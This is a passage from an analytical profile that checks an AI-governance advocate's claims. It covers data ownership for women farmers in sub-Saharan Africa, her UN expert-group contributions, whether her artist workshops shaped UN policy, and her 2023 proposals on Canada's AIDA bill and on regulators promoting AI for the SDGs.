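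The lower figure leaves out livestock and food processing, and processing is typically women's work. According to FAO's *The Status of Women in Agrifood Systems in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), women are 43 per cent of the region's agricultural workers but 63 per cent of its off-farm food system workers. The report also finds that 76 per cent of the region's working women have jobs in the food system. If "produce" includes processing and selling, the brief's literal claim about the share of women who produce food may therefore be closer to the truth than the old claim about labour from which it seems to come.

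The brief's clearest error concerns what women could achieve with equal resources. Straight after the 43 per cent figure, it adds that "this number could increase by 20-30%" if women had the same resources as men. Taken literally, this means women's share of the labour force would rise to between 52 and 56 per cent. FAO actually estimated that women with equal access to resources could raise yields on their own farms by 20 to 30 per cent, which could lift total farm output in developing countries by 2.5 to 4 per cent. The total rises much less because women control only part of production, roughly an eighth if the two ranges are consistent.

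Even if women don't do most of the work, the argument about ownership still holds, because there is good evidence that they own much less than their work would suggest. FAO reports that women in sub-Saharan Africa still have fewer secure rights than men to land, water and forests. Wikifarmer, summarising FAO findings, says women are less likely than men to own land or have secure tenure in 85 per cent of countries with data. But a government that relied on the figure of 70 per cent would plan badly in Niger and, to a lesser extent, in Uganda. National averages can mislead too, since women's share of crop labour is 32 per cent in northern Nigeria and 51 per cent in the south.

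### Is it enough to own the data?

Suppose a woman owns five years of records from her field, and they show that fertiliser and earlier planting would raise her harvest by a quarter. To get that larger harvest, she also needs money for the fertiliser, a phone if the planting advice comes by text message, and assurance that her husband's family won't take the field back once the soil improves.

FAO's explanation of the gap in yields supports the same conclusion. According to its 2011 report, women produced less than men because they used fewer inputs, such as fertiliser and improved seed, and they also had less credit. Data can't replace any of these. But women also had less access to agricultural information, and a good AI service could help with that. A record of steady harvests might also persuade a lender to lend to a woman who has no land to offer as security. The brief doesn't make this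 argument, but it would be one of the better reasons for helping women to own their data.

Legal ownership may also change less than the brief suggests. According to Wikifarmer, FAO found only a weak link between strong laws on women's land rights and the gaps that remain in practice. FAO blames poor enforcement and women's limited knowledge of their rights, among other things. A right to data could have the same problems, perhaps sooner, because a woman can't see a company copying her records the way she can see a neighbour ploughing her field.

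A woman farmer also has little bargaining power on her own, because a company that wants to train a forecasting system needs records from thousands of farms and can easily do without hers. If 5,000 women pool their records, the company has a reason to negotiate, and they could ask for free forecasts or a share of the revenue. This makes a co-operative, or a trust with women among its trustees, more promising than individual ownership. Members would still need time for meetings, and FAO describes women who already combine farm work with unpaid care, often at the same time.

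FAO's remedies go beyond data. Its April 2026 report on women in sub-Saharan Africa's food systems stresses social protection, challenging discriminatory norms and investing in women from farm to market, according to Down To Earth's *Women's participation in sub-Saharan Africa's agrifood systems presents a $53 billion economic opportunity* (2026). The brief is compatible with this programme, as it recommends new funding and investment models and lists colonial-era property rights as one possible barrier to women's power. But none of its eleven recommendations is for governments to reform land law or extend farm credit, and women who lack both land rights and credit will find it hard to profit from their data.

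### Where is the environment in this?

For Goddard and her co-authors, the environmental question is mainly who controls data about natural resources. They write that "our collective capacity to safeguard the future of our planet" rests on this data. Better data can help people protect a river or a forest, but it can also help them deplete it faster. Catch records that show a biologist where fish are disappearing also show a crew where the remaining fish are. Women's ownership of the data wouldn't remove the temptation to overfish, because women need income too. A trust with conservation written into its deed would deal with the problem more directly.

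The brief barely covers the energy and water that AI itself consumes. Its tenth recommendation mentions the "ESG of AI" without explaining what an assessment should measure, and its reading list includes Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, whose subtitle refers to the technology's "planetary costs". At the same conference, an hour after the workshop ended, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face was due to speak on how to measure AI's carbon emissions. Her topic is directly relevant to the brief's proposals, because a service that helps farmers use less water in their fields also uses electricity, and often water, in a data centre. A ministry that followed the brief could find out who owned the service's data without learning whether the service had saved any water overall.

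## What has she proposed at the United Nations, and what came of it?

Goddard says she belonged to two United Nations expert groups. She contributed a paper to one of them in 2020, and in 2023 she prepared a statement for a UN forum. AIIA claims that its workshops with artists led to UN policies. UN records confirm the paper and the statement but contain little to support the claim about policy.

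### The two expert groups

The biography that accompanies Goddard's RBC Borealis interview names the two groups. UN staff invite specialists to such groups to advise them, often for only a few days, and no government has to follow the advice. AIIA's description of her as "a United Nations expert on AI policy and governance" is less exact and could suggest a standing post.

One group dealt with the role of public institutions in the "transformative impact of new technologies". According to UNPOG, a UN public administration office in South Korea, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) held a meeting with that title in New York on 6 and 7 December 2018. Participants discussed how governments could use new technologies for human welfare, and the risks of doing so. The evidence that Goddard took part comes from her own biographies.

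Her role in the other group is better documented. The group met online from 4 to 7 August 2020 to discuss how digital technology could help bring about a "socially just transition". Trade unions first used the idea of a just transition to argue for protecting workers who lose their jobs as countries give up fossil fuels. The UN uses it more broadly to mean a move to sustainable development that shares the costs and benefits fairly. Over 80 experts took part, according to UN DESA's meeting page, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development*. Goddard's paper made recommendations for ensuring that AI serves social development and everyone's well-being. UN DESA lists it without a summary, among about 25 papers and presentations.

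The experts' advice was meant for a report by the UN Secretary-General, which the Commission for Social Development would discuss in February 2021. Goddard therefore had a chance to influence a UN text, as did dozens of others.

### What was Art Impact AI?

AIIA traces its influence at the UN to Art Impact AI, its 2019 workshops for artists. Global News' *Country-wide workshops teach artists about artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that AIIA was holding them in every province and territory. AIIA counts about 250 participating artists, an average of about 19 per province or territory if the workshops reached all 13.

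In Iqaluit, the capital of Nunavut, Goddard asked how the territory's people wanted AI to serve them. Rohner reported in *How could artificial intelligence serve Nunavummiut?* that Goddard said people should always question why they need or want the technology. According to artsnb, New Brunswick's arts board, the Fredericton workshop was free and bilingual, led in French by Goddard and in English by Jerrold McGrath, a creative entrepreneur. The organisers explained what AI could do and its possible social and political effects, and collected the artists' recommendations. Artists from groups with little presence in AI also designed games that got people talking about facial recognition and automated decisions.

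In *Emerging Scientific Orientations in Machine Learning System Design and Best Curatorial Practices*, a chapter she seems to have written around 2021, Goddard gives her reasons for involving artists. Quebec's Civil Code requires consent to be free and informed, and people can't give informed consent to a use of their data that they don't understand. She cites research that found that the arts are among the most effective ways to explain new technologies to large numbers of citizens. The chapter's author's note already calls her a member of Canada's Advisory Council on AI.

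That is a good argument for public education, but it covers only half of what the Code requires. A visitor to an installation on facial recognition may learn how the technology works, but she won't learn what her landlord's camera company does with her picture. Even if she is informed, her consent is hardly free if she can't rent the flat without agreeing to the camera.

The chapter's main example is PearAI.Art, a project Goddard began after an image generator produced a pear shape from the words "woman", "beauty" and "imperfection". Women used an app to submit nine words of their own to redefine femininity, beauty and imperfection. Within a month she had nearly 2,000 words from more than 40 countries. The project shows that art can draw people into a technical question. Goddard wanted researchers to use the words to reduce gender bias in image generators, but that phase had not yet begun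 when she wrote the chapter.

### Did the workshops lead to UN policies?

Goddard told RBC Borealis that workshops by AI Impact Alliance (AIIA) led the UN to adopt recommendations on the role of civil society and the arts in digital governance. On its project page *The Art + AI Platform*, AIIA says the recommendations in her Art Impact report "resulted in international public policies" on the arts. On its "What we do" page, AIIA describes the 2019 workshops as "leading to UN policies" on art in digital governance, but makes the weaker claim that Goddard's own work "has contributed to" international policies on the arts and civil society.

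None of these pages names a policy, but Goddard writes in her chapter that recent UN recommendations emphasise civil society and the arts. Her only source is the August 2020 expert meeting, and the passage she quotes from it is about the digital divide. If the experts did endorse the arts in their report, that would be advice to the UN, and it would become UN policy only if member states adopted it.

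Sheridan (2020), in *SPRU experts give recommendations to UN DESA*, lists conclusions from the meeting on inequality, education and retraining, transparent digital standards and individual digital rights, but doesn't mention the arts. She was writing for the University of Sussex about two of its own researchers who took part, so she may have left out points that mattered more to others.

The Secretary-General's report, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (United Nations, 2020), followed in November 2020. Much of it is close to Goddard's thinking. The Secretary-General wants lawmakers to take an "inclusive and participative approach" to digital technologies, and governments to work with groups including civil society organisations, women and Indigenous peoples. He also wants governments to steer innovation towards sustainable development, for example through state-funded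 programmes or public investment banks that create demand for the technologies they want.

The arts appear once, in a passage on fellowships that would bring people from "science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics" into government to help make policy. This resembles Deborah Stine's proposal, in another paper on UN DESA's list, for an international fellowship programme on science policy for the SDGs. The idea of steering innovation also has a better-documented source than Goddard in Tommaso Ciarli of Sussex, who gave a presentation on it. Sheridan reports that Ciarli told the meeting that research priorities were weakly aligned with society's needs. The Secretary-General makes nearly the same point but cites a forthcoming UN trade and development report for it, and none of his 78 footnotes cites Goddard.

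The UN Commission for Social Development discussed the report at a panel on 8 February 2021. In the Commission's *Chair's Summary* (2021), the chair called for a "whole-of-society public debate" about the risks and ethics of digital technologies. Goddard would agree, and workshops with artists would be one way to hold such a debate, but the chair doesn't mention the arts.

Three days later the chair submitted a draft resolution, the UN Commission for Social Development's *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2021). It invites governments to work with civil society organisations, among others, to remove barriers to digital inclusion, and it reaffirms a commitment to women's full participation in decisions about information technology. It mentions neither the arts nor AI. It also omits the Secretary-General's recommendations on participatory digital governance and on steering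 innovation, the two closest to Goddard's programme. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted the final version, also titled *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2021), as resolution 2021/10. Member states could have changed the draft before it was adopted, but adding the arts would have meant introducing a new subject.

The passages on civil society are weak evidence of Goddard's influence, because UN texts routinely call for its involvement and these would probably have done so without her. A passage on artists in digital governance would be stronger evidence, since no other title on UN DESA's list of papers mentions the arts, but neither the Secretary-General's recommendations nor the draft resolution contains one.

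She may still have influenced the experts' discussion or their report. She or AIIA could show this by pointing to a passage that UN staff added after reading her paper, or to a staff member's statement that they had used it.

### The 2023 statement and Canada's AI bill

Goddard's most specific proposals to the UN are in a two-page statement for the Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation for the SDGs, the STI Forum, dated 4 May 2023. Goddard (2023), in *The role of AI regulation and data governance*, presented Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as an example of how regulation could speed up progress on the goals. The government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. Her summary made AIDA sound broader than it was:

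| Goddard's summary | The bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| It helps citizens to benefit from the digital economy and modernises the law | These aims come from the preamble to the whole of Bill C-27, not from AIDA's own statement of purpose |
| It protects a diversity of values, including privacy and Indigenous rights | The preamble refers to Canadian norms and values, including privacy, but not to Indigenous rights |
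| It sets common requirements for AI systems, to make trade easier | This is close to one of AIDA's two stated purposes; the other was to prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm |
| It covers "a number of systemic impacts" | AIDA had rules on biased output, but it defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual |
| "Harm" and "high impact" have yet to be defined | The bill defined harm and left "high-impact system" to later regulations |

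AIDA's definition of harm matters for Goddard's concerns. Suppose a forecasting service gives poor advice to farmers in a region where most of the growers are women. AIDA would have recognised the economic loss of each woman who lost part of her crop. If the region then fell behind its neighbours and its young people left, the community would suffer too, but AIDA had no category for that harm. The bill also did not apply to federal government institutions, so it would not have covered a federal department that used AI to decide who received a benefit. Participants at Goddard's 2018 conference had wanted auditors to examine that kind of system.

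The statement also contains her own demands, which are stronger than the summary. She warned that companies could shape the definitions in AI law much more easily than small civil society organisations. She asked governments to explore shared control of natural resource data, as in the policy brief she had just co-written. She also wanted AI laws to incorporate the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and respect Indigenous data sovereignty.

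The request had some legal force in Canada, even though the declaration isn't a treaty. A 2021 federal law commits the government to making Canadian laws consistent with the declaration, in consultation with Indigenous peoples. The declaration recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. It doesn't mention data, so lawmakers would still have to decide which data count as heritage or knowledge. A recording of an elder's stories clearly would, but it's harder to say whether a satellite image of the community's forest would.

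Goddard also argued that AI poses more risks to women than to men, and that gender equality should be considered in every aspect of AI and data governance because the SDGs depend on one another. She gave no evidence for the comparison of risks, and it is too general to apply to every system. A recruitment tool trained on records of a company's mostly male staff may well harm women more, while a policing tool may harm men more because the police stop and arrest more men. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, since a regulator that checks every system for different effects on women and men would find both problems.

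AIDA never became law because Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament at Justin Trudeau's request. Nobody can say whether the act would have helped with any of the SDGs. Canada published a new AI strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. A strategy can direct money and attention towards the goals, but it can't by itself create a right to appeal or impose fines on companies that break the rules.

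### Should regulators also promote good uses of AI?

Goddard's last and most original proposal in the statement was to give whoever carries out AI laws a second responsibility besides preventing harm: "to ensure that AI and data are used for SDGs". They could do this through funding, investment strategies and other incentives.

The case for this is that a regulator who only prevents harm can't make anyone build a useful system. If no company sees a profit in software that detects crop disease on small farms, a safety rule won't change that. A UN advisory body later made a related point in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), warning of "missed uses", benefits that people never get because trust, capacity or effective governance is lacking.

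But critics of AIDA had already objected to a similar combination of roles. The minister responsible for innovation and industry would have enforced the act while also leading a department that promotes Canadian AI companies, and so would have had a reason to go easy on them. The AI and data commissioner would have been an official in the same department.

Goddard would replace commercial growth with the SDGs. They are a better purpose for public money, but the conflict of interest remains. Suppose the regulator pays for an AI system that reads chest X-rays in rural clinics, and the country's tuberculosis figures improve. Two years later, doctors report that the system misses the disease more often in women. The regulator must then decide whether to suspend a project that it chose, paid for and has cited as a success. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy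 Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress divided the two jobs in 1974.

Governments can both fund AI for the SDGs and regulate it if one agency provides the funding and an independent regulator checks those projects by the same rules as everyone else's. Goddard's wording allows this, because "persons/teams/institutions" is plural, but she doesn't ask for the separation. She had particular reason to ask for it, since participants at her 2018 conference wanted an independent oversight body.

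UN advisers have also linked the two tasks, though at the level of government as a whole. IISD's *UN paper discusses governments' role in regulating and using AI* summarises a paper on how governments can regulate AI while using it for goals such as ending poverty and improving education. In its *Report on the twenty-third session* (2024), the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration proposed principles for the public sector's regulation and use of AI, so that its spread "reinforces implementation of the 2030 Agenda". Both came after Goddard's statement and show that the idea had become common at the UN, but not that anyone there got it from her.

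### How close is the UN's own approach?

Members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*. Like Goddard, they base AI governance on both human rights and the SDGs. They also want governments to develop AI governance alongside data governance and "data commons", or shared pools of data, an aim close to that of her data co-operatives and trusts.

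They are more concerned than she is with relations between countries. They examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Canada was one of only seven countries that took part in all seven. This is a reason to be cautious about offering a Canadian bill as an example to the world. Canada already had a say in those initiatives, and a country that had no say may need computing power and trained staff before it needs a law like AIDA.

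The advisory body also proposes dividing up the work that Goddard would give to regulators. A scientific panel would publish research on neglected areas where AI could help with the SDGs. Governments would compare policies at a twice-yearly dialogue, a separate exchange would deal with technical standards, and a global fund would pay for access to AI. None would have to judge the safety of projects it had financed. The General Assembly created the panel and a yearly dialogue in August 2025.

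Civil society would have a smaller role than Goddard wants. The United Nations advisers suggest that part of each dialogue might draw on "expertise and inputs" from technology companies and civil society. A local charity would only be consulted, and in the same session as some of the richest companies in the world.

At a special meeting on AI in 2025, Bob Rae, the Canadian ambassador and president of the Economic and Social Council, said that AI should not be controlled by only a few actors. He asked whether the world could have a system of AI governance "that empowers people" (ECOSOC, 2025). Goddard had been saying much the same since 2018. But the meeting's main concern was the digital divide that keeps developing countries from benefiting fully from AI, and a country could close that divide while leaving every decision about AI to its government and a few companies.

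Some academics would go further and add an eighteenth SDG on AI. This would give AI its own targets and indicators, which Goddard's proposals lack. But it could also encourage governments to count AI projects instead of asking whether those projects reduce hunger or help girls stay in school. Goddard's approach avoids that problem by treating AI as a means to the existing goals.
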